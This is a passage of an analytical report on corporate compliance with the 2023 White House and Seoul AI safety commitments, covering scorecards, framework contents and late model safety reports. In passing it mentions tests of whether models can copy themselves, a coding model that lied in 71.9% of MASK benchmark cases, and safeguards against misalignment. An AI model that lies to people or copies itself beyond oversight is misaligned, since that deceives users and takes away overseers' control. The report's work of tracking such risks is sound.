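Wang and colleagues give the score for model-weight security as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, where they also state that 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. The two figures differ because the study treats Palantir inconsistently. The detailed record gives Palantir a default pass on all three security indicators because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models, but the list of 11 companies with zero includes it.

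Each of the 16 companies received three scores for weight security, 48 in all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two passes each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight, or 16.7%. Palantir's three default passes raise the total to 11, or 22.9%. The overall average of 53.3% also includes those three passes; without them, it would be 52.7%. Different published abstracts give the overall average as 52%, 53% or 54%, but these differences are too small to matter.

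The best solution is probably to leave Palantir out, which gives eight out of 45, or about 18%. The default pass was also somewhat arbitrary, because Scale AI did not get one even though the researchers scored it on Donovan, a military planning product. Weight security has the lowest score under every version.

It is much harder to tell how many of the zeros reflect poor security. IBM sells protection against insider threats but does not clearly disclose whether it protects its own models in the same way. Meta had stated that it intended to set up insider-threat detection, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more without helping thieves, because each of the three measures had been disclosed by at least one company. This argument is convincing for disclosing that a programme exists, but less so for disclosing the details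 outsiders would need to judge whether it works.

Wang and colleagues held companies to a stricter standard on bug bounties than the White House commitment did. The commitment let companies either set up a new bounty or add their AI systems to an existing one. Wang and colleagues counted these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one, as the commitment allowed, scored 50%. Five companies, including Google and Meta, were in this position. Inflection could not have met both indicators, because it had no existing bounty to extend. If either route counts as compliance, eight of the 16 companies complied, and the score rises from 34% to 50%.

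OpenAI's full marks for bug bounties look too generous, at least on the strict reading of the commitment. The researchers credited the company with extending its bounty to "model issues", citing an OpenAI document from 2023, but that year's rules excluded model safety issues. In July 2024, Transformer still listed this exclusion among OpenAI's failures.

Results varied widely by indicator. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum, because all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group that a government agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. They were also the only companies to document red-teaming for every risk on the White House list. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand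 the technology.

### What journalists found and what companies claimed

Two reviews marked the first anniversary of the commitments in July 2024. They were less systematic than the study but used evidence it excluded.

Six of the seven original signatories, all but Inflection, replied to MIT Technology Review. The magazine rated their progress on red-teaming as good and concluded that information sharing needed more work. All six said that both internal and external testers probed their models. Wang and colleagues later found adequate public documentation of external red-teaming for only four of them, not for Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft had told the magazine that it worked with NewsGuard, an organisation that promotes journalistic integrity, to evaluate its image tool's deepfake risk. The study's finding does not refute the companies' claim, because they may have told the magazine more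 than they had published, or the researchers may have set a higher standard for what counts as red-teaming.

The magazine could not verify the replies either. Brandie Nonnecke, who directs a technology policy centre at Berkeley, told it that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". The magazine's review and the later study are not fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani commented on the replies for the magazine and then co-wrote the study.

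In Transformer, Zach Stein-Perlman rated compliance more favourably than the study did but was more critical of its substance. He thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often implementing them weakly. His view can be reconciled with the study's results, because Transformer was mainly discussing the leading companies, and the six forum members averaged 74.4% in the study. A company can also technically meet a vague commitment without publishing enough to pass an indicator.

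The two largely agree on specific points. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which matches Transformer's report. They found none for Amazon either. Grant Fergusson of EPIC complained to Transformer that companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming without publishing the results. Wang and colleagues also found that Amazon, Google and Meta described their methods of adversarial testing but did not report the results.

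By the end of 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce had published material about how they were meeting the commitments. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of it. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, but had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta claimed to have met the second commitment, on information sharing, by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted only information sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Meta's reading would leave the second commitment adding very little, because the sixth already requires public reports, although the White House text does not clearly rule that reading out.

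The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that listed each of its voluntary commitments alongside what it had done about them, and recommended that other companies publish something similar. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the company did enough.

### Where the commitments stand now

Early in 2025, Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had noticed the change, which Anthropic appeared not to have announced. A separate Biden-era pledge, on AI-generated sexual abuse images, stayed up. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias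 And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Removing the list broke none of the eight promises, since the White House text does not require companies to display them, but it made the pledge easier to forget. Anthropic's account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, covers much of the same ground as the White House list, including red-teaming, bug bounties, information sharing and public reports. But those sections cite other pledges as the relevant ones, chiefly the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct.

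Anthropic has therefore continued much of the work but no longer presents it as a promise to the White House. This is roughly what one would expect if the 2023 pledge required little beyond what the company already wanted to do. But the Seoul commitments, new laws and customers' expectations could equally have kept these practices going, so the case is weak evidence of how demanding the pledge was.

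The same account shows that the 2024 scores can go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues failed Anthropic on limiting access to model weights because its policy described access controls without specifically applying them to the weights. Anthropic now states that two-party controls and checks on each user's access protect its models, which might earn it the point. Claude also has a voice now, so Anthropic can no longer say that Claude produces no audio. Anthropic would probably still pass on provenance, because the White House text exempts the default voices of AI assistants.

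The study appeared in conference proceedings in October 2025 but kept its December 2024 cut-off, when OpenAI's flagship was o1 and Anthropic's was a version of Claude 3.5. Its scores therefore don't measure what the companies do today. Later scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's index, use different and broader standards, so changes in their grades don't show how the study's scores would have changed.

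The US AI Safety Institute, whose consortium earned every company a pass, has a new name and has been "a bit player" in recent debates, according to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026). Anthropic still lists the renamed body among the organisations that test its models, so at least some of the cooperation has survived the change of administration.

The Trump administration has adopted an approach similar to the 2023 list without reviving it. Sanger thinks the Joint Commitment, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, closely echoes the earlier pledge. All of the six except xAI had also signed in 2023, but the other 11 of the original 16 signatories did not sign the new commitment. The Joint Commitment calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord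 to ‘self-police’ AI development*. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. None of the steps AP described concerns watermarks, bug bounties or public reports, so the new document does not obviously replace the old one.

Unlike the 2023 list, the new pledge provides for checks. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These checks apply to the new promises, so for the 2023 ones the public still has to rely on what each company chooses to publish.

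## How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework. Only six of those frameworks contained all the main elements the commitments call for. Nobody has measured how often companies follow their frameworks when they develop and release models, but at least one company released a model that exceeded a limit the company had published a week earlier.

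A company can comply with the Seoul commitments at three levels: publishing a framework, giving it the right contents, and following it. The commitments call for all three.

### Who published a framework

The most useful record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of the companies' documents. In December 2025 it listed six signatories that had no framework, and listed IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had only summarised its existing practices for governing AI, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI, which runs on a phone or similar product instead of in a data centre.

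| Company | Framework published | By the Paris summit, February 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes |
| Magic* | 2024 | Yes |
| Naver | 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | Early February 2025 | Probably |
| Cohere | Early February 2025 | Probably |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Probably |
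| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version on 20 August 2025 | Draft only |
| Nvidia* | Later in 2025 | No |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices only | No |
| Samsung Electronics | Framework for on-device AI only | No |
| 01.AI*, Inflection, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None by December 2025 | No |

*Signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

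Some of these dates are inferences. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only a year for Naver and Amazon. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which keeps a copy of METR's index from March 2026, gives exact dates for Meta and Microsoft. METR seems to list the frameworks in order of publication, with G42 and Cohere between Meta and Microsoft, and Amazon between Microsoft and xAI. If so, G42, Cohere and Amazon probably all met the deadline. An earlier copy of METR's index, from when xAI had only a draft, still lists Nvidia among the companies without a framework, so Nvidia missed the deadline.

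xAI's draft did very little. xAI (2025) expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development", so it covered none of the models that the company was then selling or training. The copy on xAI's website carries the date 20 February, after the summit, but xAI probably released the draft on 10 February, since it promised an update within three months and that update was due on 10 May. xAI missed the May date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, citing the Midas Project. The full version from xAI (2025) came on 20 August, six months after the Paris summit. There have been at least two more since. On 30 December, xAI (2025) issued a framework that it says complies with California's new law, and the latest from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June.

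*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to publish, including IBM and Samsung. Counting those two seems to fit the wording of the commitments, in which the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks". The promise to publish has no exception for companies that trail the leaders, which weakens any objection from Samsung that it has no frontier models. Naver and Cohere also trail the leaders, and both published frameworks.

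The gaps have been slow to close. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented, probably by mistake, since METR found no such document a few weeks later.

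Lack of capacity, the managerial school's usual explanation for non-compliance, does not explain much here. Writing a framework takes a few knowledgeable people some months, and Magic, a small start-up, wrote one before it signed. IBM and Samsung could easily have done the same. Lack of capacity is a more plausible explanation for Inflection, which had lost most of its staff, and for MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed three days before the deadline, though it becomes less plausible as the months pass. Nationality predicts publication better than size does. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework by December 2025, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. American companies may have faced more pressure from journalists, staff and each other, but with so few companies this is a guess.

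Chinese companies have also made domestic promises, called the AI Safety Commitments. METR's index lists an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how these mirror the Seoul commitments and how DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have converged with Western companies. DeepSeek therefore seems closer to the Seoul signatories than its absence from the list suggests. However, like the three Chinese companies that did sign, it had published no framework. Chinese law already requires providers of generative AI to remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. As the Future of Life Institute points out, those rules do not directly concern catastrophic risks, so they are a poor substitute for what Zhipu promised in Seoul.

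### What the frameworks contain

The December 2025 version of METR's comparison shows which of nine common elements each of the 12 frameworks includes. METR did not design the comparison to test compliance, but six of the elements match Seoul requirements fairly closely.

| Seoul requirement | METR's element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (II) | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
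| Safeguards (III) | Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Security for unreleased weights (III) | Model weight security | 11 | Naver |
| No deployment if risks stay too high (IV) | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| No development if risks stay too high (IV) | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Governance (VI) and the role of outsiders (VIII) | Accountability | 12 | None |

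Six companies have frameworks with all of these elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their frameworks also include METR's other three elements, which cover how a company draws out a model's full abilities in tests, how often it tests, and how it updates its policy.

The count rises from six to nine if it includes frameworks with only one of the two kinds of halt, since Amazon, Magic and xAI each have one. Six is the better count because the companies promised "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds, which in ordinary English means they promised to do neither.

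METR recorded whether an element was present, which is a low bar. Its excerpts show how much the frameworks differ in what they would require a company to do. Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. At OpenAI, an internal safety group can find that the safeguards are insufficient, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind lists examples of when it would consider a model's risk acceptable. One is when the model's security matches that of other models with similar capabilities, so if security is weak across the industry, weak security at Google DeepMind could be acceptable too. Naver makes perhaps the weakest commitment, saying that "in theory" there may be cases where it should not deploy a system.

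Meta's framework has a similar loophole. For models at the framework's highest risk level, Meta promises to protect against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could leave out a safeguard it finds too expensive without breaking the framework. The Seoul text has no such exception for cost, but it lets companies choose their own safeguards, so it's unclear whether Meta's wording falls short of it.

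Magic postponed most of the work, so its published policy is partly a promise to write the framework later. It promised that once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability, it would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before developing the models much further. This is sensible for a small company with no frontier model.

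The Seoul commitments also ask companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable risk, and take advice from trusted outsiders, none of which METR's table covers. The table's accountability row is especially easy to satisfy, because it counts planned arrangements as well as existing ones, and internal oversight as well as external. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was among the more specific. In it, Anthropic appointed an officer responsible for the policy, let staff report breaches anonymously, and promised an outside review about once a year. That review would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were good.

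Companies also differ in what they commit to telling governments about dangerous models. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated material risk. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, and the institute found no commitment from xAI. None of this is clearly a breach, since the companies agreed in the Seoul text to share such details with governments only "as appropriate".

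Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project tried to grade the contents more directly with the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a set of report cards on the original 16 signatories that he launched on the day of the deadline. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, gave the results nine days later. Ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to fulfil every component of the promise in public. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic did best with a B-. According to the tracker, risk thresholds were vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

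By the Midas Project's count, six of the 16 original signatories had complied fully. METR's elements also give six, all of them original signatories, but that list includes Meta, which the Midas Project failed, so the matching totals are partly coincidence. The Midas Project judged the frameworks more strictly and ten months earlier. The six Fs it gave may have gone to the six original signatories that had published no framework for severe risks, but the press release does not name the companies.

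METR's comparison found every element in six companies' frameworks, but that number would probably be lower today. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

### Whether companies follow their frameworks

The Seoul text includes a sentence about thresholds that is easy to miss: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." AGORA's copy has it near the end, after the definitions. The text does not specify who should be able to make this assessment. For anyone outside the company, it takes roughly four steps:

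1. Find the version of the framework that was in force when the company released the model. This matters because companies revise them often. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, up to version 3.4.
2. Find a rule specific enough to break, such as a maximum score on a named test.
3. Find the result in the model's system card, or in another report that the company published with the release.
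4. Compare the two and, if they conflict, read the company's explanation.

Most checks fail at the second step. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them.

The third step depends on what companies choose to publish. Readers cannot tell from a system card which tests the company left out, whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full abilities, or whether the weights are as secure as the company claims. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to publish summaries of two further reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, and to let some staff see nearly complete versions. California's law now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators took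 part. Risks from models that a company uses only internally are harder for the public to follow, because the company sends its summaries of those risk assessments to a state emergency office.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is one of the few releases that outsiders can check from start to finish. xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 used a benchmark called MASK, which measures how often a model lies. As METR quotes it, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The rule names a test, a number and a decision that depends on the number.

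A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. Its dishonesty rate was 71.9%, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's monitoring of company policies. That is nearly 22 percentage points above the limit, so by the plain wording of its framework, xAI should not have released the model until it had lowered the rate.

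xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. The reply is persuasive, since xAI used the MASK limit to manage exactly that risk. xAI has a slightly better defence in the framework's introduction, which describes the thresholds as ones that it "may utilize". But if "may" makes the limit optional, then xAI had not really set a threshold at all, and it would have failed on the contents of its framework instead.

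xAI seems to have broken its own framework. It is less certain that xAI also broke the Seoul commitments it made to the two governments, because those commitments cover only frontier models, and a fast model built for coding may not qualify.

Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied in 49% of test cases, just within the limit in xAI's framework. xAI may have trained the model until it passed, or the number may be a coincidence. Either way, the limit required little, since a model could lie in almost half of the test cases and still comply.

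This example also shows why companies' own accounts are weak evidence. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed the Seoul commitments in November 2025, it relied on survey answers from xAI and Anthropic to list both as having substantially implemented their frameworks. It listed OpenAI's implementation as in progress and could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. In 2026, the institute criticised xAI for having no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. xAI's August 2025 framework did include such a link on paper, so the criticism fits the company's conduct better than the framework itself.

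For other companies, the public documents often reveal a dispute without settling it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

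Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the safeguards would depend on an ability that the company could not reliably measure, so they might not apply when needed. Chayes and Chayes would have recommended a neutral body to settle such disagreements, but the Seoul signatories never created one.

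Outsiders sometimes cannot check compliance because a company has not published its safety tests. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a new risk assessment when a model shows "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that it had done additional safety tests, but it had not published them.

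Information sharing, one of the eight practices in the Seoul text, is similarly hard to check. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026, the forum announced that members had shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute notes that it did not specify which firms did so or what kinds of incident they reported.

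### How the rate depends on what one counts

The table gives the number and share of signatories that complied at each level. The last column includes only the seven signatories among the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.

| What counts as compliance | All 20 signatories | Original 16 | Seven leading developers |
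|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework by the Paris summit | 10 (50%) | 9 (56%) | 4 (57%) |
| Framework by the Paris summit, including xAI's draft | 11 (55%) | 10 (63%) | 5 (71%) |
| Framework by December 2025 | 12 (60%) | 10 (63%) | 5 (71%) |
| Framework with all six matching elements, December 2025 | 6 (30%) | 6 (38%) | 4 (57%) |
| Framework followed in practice | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Someone can therefore use the same documents to accurately report a rate of 71% to praise the commitments or 30% to criticise them. The original 16 signatories are the fairest group for judging whether companies met the deadline, because three of the four later signatories had only three days to write a framework. The leading developers matter most for safety, since a framework does little at a company that has no dangerous models.

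The compliance rate is higher if only companies that build advanced models are counted, but that group still includes Mistral and Zhipu, neither of which had published the full framework it had promised more than a year after the deadline. Both develop large general-purpose models, so they cannot argue, as IBM, Samsung and Inflection can, that a framework would have had little to govern.

The share of companies that follow their frameworks can't be counted the same way as the share that published one, because a company publishes a framework once but has to follow it at every release. xAI broke its limit with one model and barely met it with another, so it would fail in a count of companies but score 50% in a count of those two releases. Neither method would be reliable yet, since the releases that outsiders can check are mostly from companies that wrote precise rules and published their results.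 xAI's breach was easy to find partly because its rule was unusually clear. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without having set a numerical limit to check it against.

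## Whether breaches fall on the costly promises

xAI's limit on dishonesty was clear, and the company exceeded it instead of holding back a product. The enforcement school expects breaches of this kind, where compliance costs money, time or secrecy. The managerial school expects most breaches where the wording is vague or the company lacks the means to comply. A promise can be both costly and vague, so a fair test has to separate the two.

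### A test on 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 parts of the White House commitments, which makes a rough test possible. The first step is to label each part based on the White House wording alone.

An indicator counts as costly if even a modest, honest effort to meet it would take substantial specialist work, slow research or a release, or reveal something companies prefer to keep private. It counts as vague if the wording names no act or product that an outsider could look for. "Advancing privacy" is vague, for example, but joining a forum is not. Ideally, whoever assigns the labels would not know the scores. These labels are not truly blind because the most extreme scores are hard to forget, so the doubtful ones need checking.

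| Label | Indicators, with the number of companies that passed | Pass rate | Without default passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly and clear | Internal red-teaming (7), external red-teaming (8), red-teaming for every listed risk (2), insider-threat programme (2), limits on access to weights (4), marking audio (14), marking images (15), tool for checking content (15), reporting safety evaluations (5), reporting adversarial tests (5) | 48% | 38% |
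| Costly and vague | Sharing information with companies (9), sharing it with government (2), sharing information on risks through a forum (7), secure environment for weights (5), empowering trust and safety teams (2) | 31% | 30% |
| Cheap and clear | Joining a forum (16), new bug bounty (4), AI in an existing bounty (7), reporting capabilities (16), limitations (12), appropriate uses (12), inappropriate uses (15) and societal risks (7) | 70% | 70% |
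| Cheap and vague | Work on provenance standards (15), safety research (12), privacy (10), protecting children (11), AI for society's problems (9), education (8), helping citizens understand AI (0) | 58% | 55% |

The last column leaves out 36 passes that companies received by default, mostly because their models produced no images or audio. With those passes excluded, cost predicts failure considerably better than vagueness does. The pass rate was 35% for costly indicators and 63% for cheap ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. It was 53% for clear indicators and 44% for vague ones, a gap of 9 points.

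Most of the extreme scores fit this pattern. The two indicators that every company passed, joining a forum and reporting capabilities, are both cheap, and Wang and colleagues note that companies had market reasons to report capabilities anyway. Red-teaming for every listed risk and sharing information with the government are both costly, and only two companies passed those indicators.

The promise to help citizens understand AI is the obvious exception, because it is inexpensive and vague, yet no company passed. The researchers required a lasting educational initiative that covered the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers gave OpenAI no credit for it because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans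 to help draft principles for an AI system, but the researchers counted this as consultation, not education.

A more lenient scorer would have given credit for at least the fund. Wang and colleagues were more lenient on the equally vague promise to protect children, giving credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Scores on vague promises therefore depend heavily on how strict the scorer is. Without the indicator on citizens, the gap between clear and vague promises shrinks to about 5 points.

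Secrecy is a bigger problem for the test. The enforcement school holds that companies are tempted to break promises that require them to give up secrecy. But the study scored only published evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise in secret.

The seven indicators on public reports largely avoid this problem, because that commitment is a promise to publish. All seven are fairly clear. The pass rate was 78% on the five less demanding ones, such as capabilities and inappropriate uses. The two more demanding ones require companies to publish the results of safety evaluations and adversarial tests, which might embarrass them, and the pass rate there was 31%.

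Some of these zeros may not be breaches. Nvidia published safety test results but failed the indicator on safety evaluations because none of the tests covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The White House promise applied only to models above a certain level, and several signatories had no model for which a weapons test made much sense.

A comparison of companies supports this objection. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum passed 66% of the costly indicators and 81% of the less costly ones, while the other ten companies passed 13% and 52%. The leaders did far better than the other ten on the promises most likely to slow them down, though they should have done badly on these if temptation were the main problem.

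A likely explanation for the poor results outside the forum is that many of the costly promises concern dangers and assets that mainly the leading developers have. Lack of money cannot explain those results, since Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are all rich. The gap of about 15 points among forum members is a better estimate of the effect of cost, though a few different scoring decisions could change it noticeably.

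The numbers are small for the whole sample too. Counting every pass, an average of 6.8 companies passed each costly indicator and 10.3 passed each cheap one. If cost made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in 20. That calculation treats the indicators as independent, but a company that publishes a detailed security policy can pass several at once, so such a gap would arise by chance somewhat more often than that.

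Relabelling some of the indicators also changes the size of the gap, though not its direction. Companies have their own reasons to protect their weights, and "empowering" a team need not cost much. If those four indicators count as cheap, the gap falls from 28 points to 11. Several companies had also already helped to build the technology for marking AI content. If those three indicators count as cheap instead, the gap rises to 36.

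The indicator test therefore modestly supports the enforcement school's account of which promises fail, but not its account of which companies fail. Only individual cases can show whether a company chose to break a clear promise it could have kept.

### Safety reports that came late or never

The best-documented cases concern safety reports on new models in 2025. The White House list requires a report for every significant new release in scope, and the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, includes public reporting among current best practices. Neither sets a deadline, but a report is most useful when people start using the model.

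| Product | Public release | Safety report | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had tested the product rigorously |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Brief version after 22 days, detailed one after 34 | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | No reply to questions |

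Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins". On 3 April, the head of product for Gemini said that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental, and that Google had already tested it for safety. According to TIME, Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, a few days earlier. This was plainly a significant public release, which the White House promise covers.

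Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the model was almost certainly covered by the White House commitments. Google told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", but had not published one a week later. The first version, published on 16 April, had only a brief section on safety. The fuller version of 28 April described "significant", though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas including hacking, which is the kind of finding outsiders would want on the day of release.

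It seems fair to say that Google kept a clear promise late. The text sets no deadline, so Google can say that it eventually reported as promised, but a report that comes a month after hundreds of millions of people get the model defeats much of the purpose.

Neither of the managerial school's usual excuses fits well. Google had published reports on earlier models and said it had finished the tests on this one. To comply, it only needed to write up the results sooner or release the model a few weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were releasing models too quickly in their "competitive rush". When a company faces almost no punishment, even the small gain from releasing a model three weeks earlier may be enough reason to break a commitment.

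The case under the Seoul commitments is weaker. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that Google violated two of them. One is commitment I, to assess risks before deployment. But a late report does not show that the assessment was late, and PauseAI claims only that Google broke the spirit of that commitment.

The second is commitment VIII, to explain what part outsiders play in assessing models. Google did not answer direct questions in April about whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its later reports mentioned outside testers without naming them. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation, but the commitment is unclear about whether companies must give this explanation for each model or only for their general practice.

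In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a breach of trust. Google then told TIME that the testers included the UK's AI Security Institute and three private organisations, and that the institute had received the model only after its release. The promise looks easy to keep, since naming the testers in April would have taken one sentence, but that sentence would also have revealed that the British government had no access before the public did. This may be why Google was slow to answer.

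The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, set a timetable for reports, and name its outside testers. These requests follow the managerial approach, since they would remove the ambiguity Google had relied on. Google replied that it was already fulfilling its public commitments, but did not take up any of the requests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

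GPT-4.1 is a better example of ambiguity. OpenAI said the model outperformed some of its existing models, especially at programming, according to a TechCrunch story that AllSides (2025) reposted. But OpenAI also argued that its reasoning models were stronger on many tests, so GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on the ambiguous scope clause in the White House commitments. OpenAI owed a report if the clause compares new models with the leading models of mid-2023, but not if it compares them with those leading on the day of release. The Seoul definition of frontier AI also suggests that it owed none. OpenAI therefore probably violated the wording of neither commitment, and the managerial school can fairly call this a problem of wording. But OpenAI routinely wrote such reports and could have published one with modest effort, and it chose the interpretation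 that favoured itself.

xAI had no such defence for Grok 4. It had signed only the Seoul text, but it described the model as state of the art, so the model was clearly at the frontier. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, got no reply when she asked the company whether a report existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless".

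xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has seven pages of text and was the company's first model card, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI's promise to report publicly had been in force since May 2024. The company published the Grok 4 report more than a month late, and it seems not to have published one for any earlier frontier model released after the promise took effect.

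xAI must have had the resources to write seven pages, but the contents suggest another reason publishing them might have been difficult. On a test of practical virology problems, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI judged the overall risk of misuse to be low, partly because it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. But the evaluations cover the versions customers were using in August, so readers cannot tell which filters were in place in July.

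xAI's reporting later improved. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, covers similar tests for the next version. Criticism may have caused the change, but so may the law, since California had by then passed its rules on frontier AI.

These cases do not show how often companies report late, because they came to light through critics who chose which companies to scrutinize. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, as Nolan points out, but it prompted no parliamentary letter.

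### Access before release and notice after an incident

Letting a government test an unreleased model can burden a developer more than publishing a report, because testing may delay the release and lets outsiders see the product before competitors do. At the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

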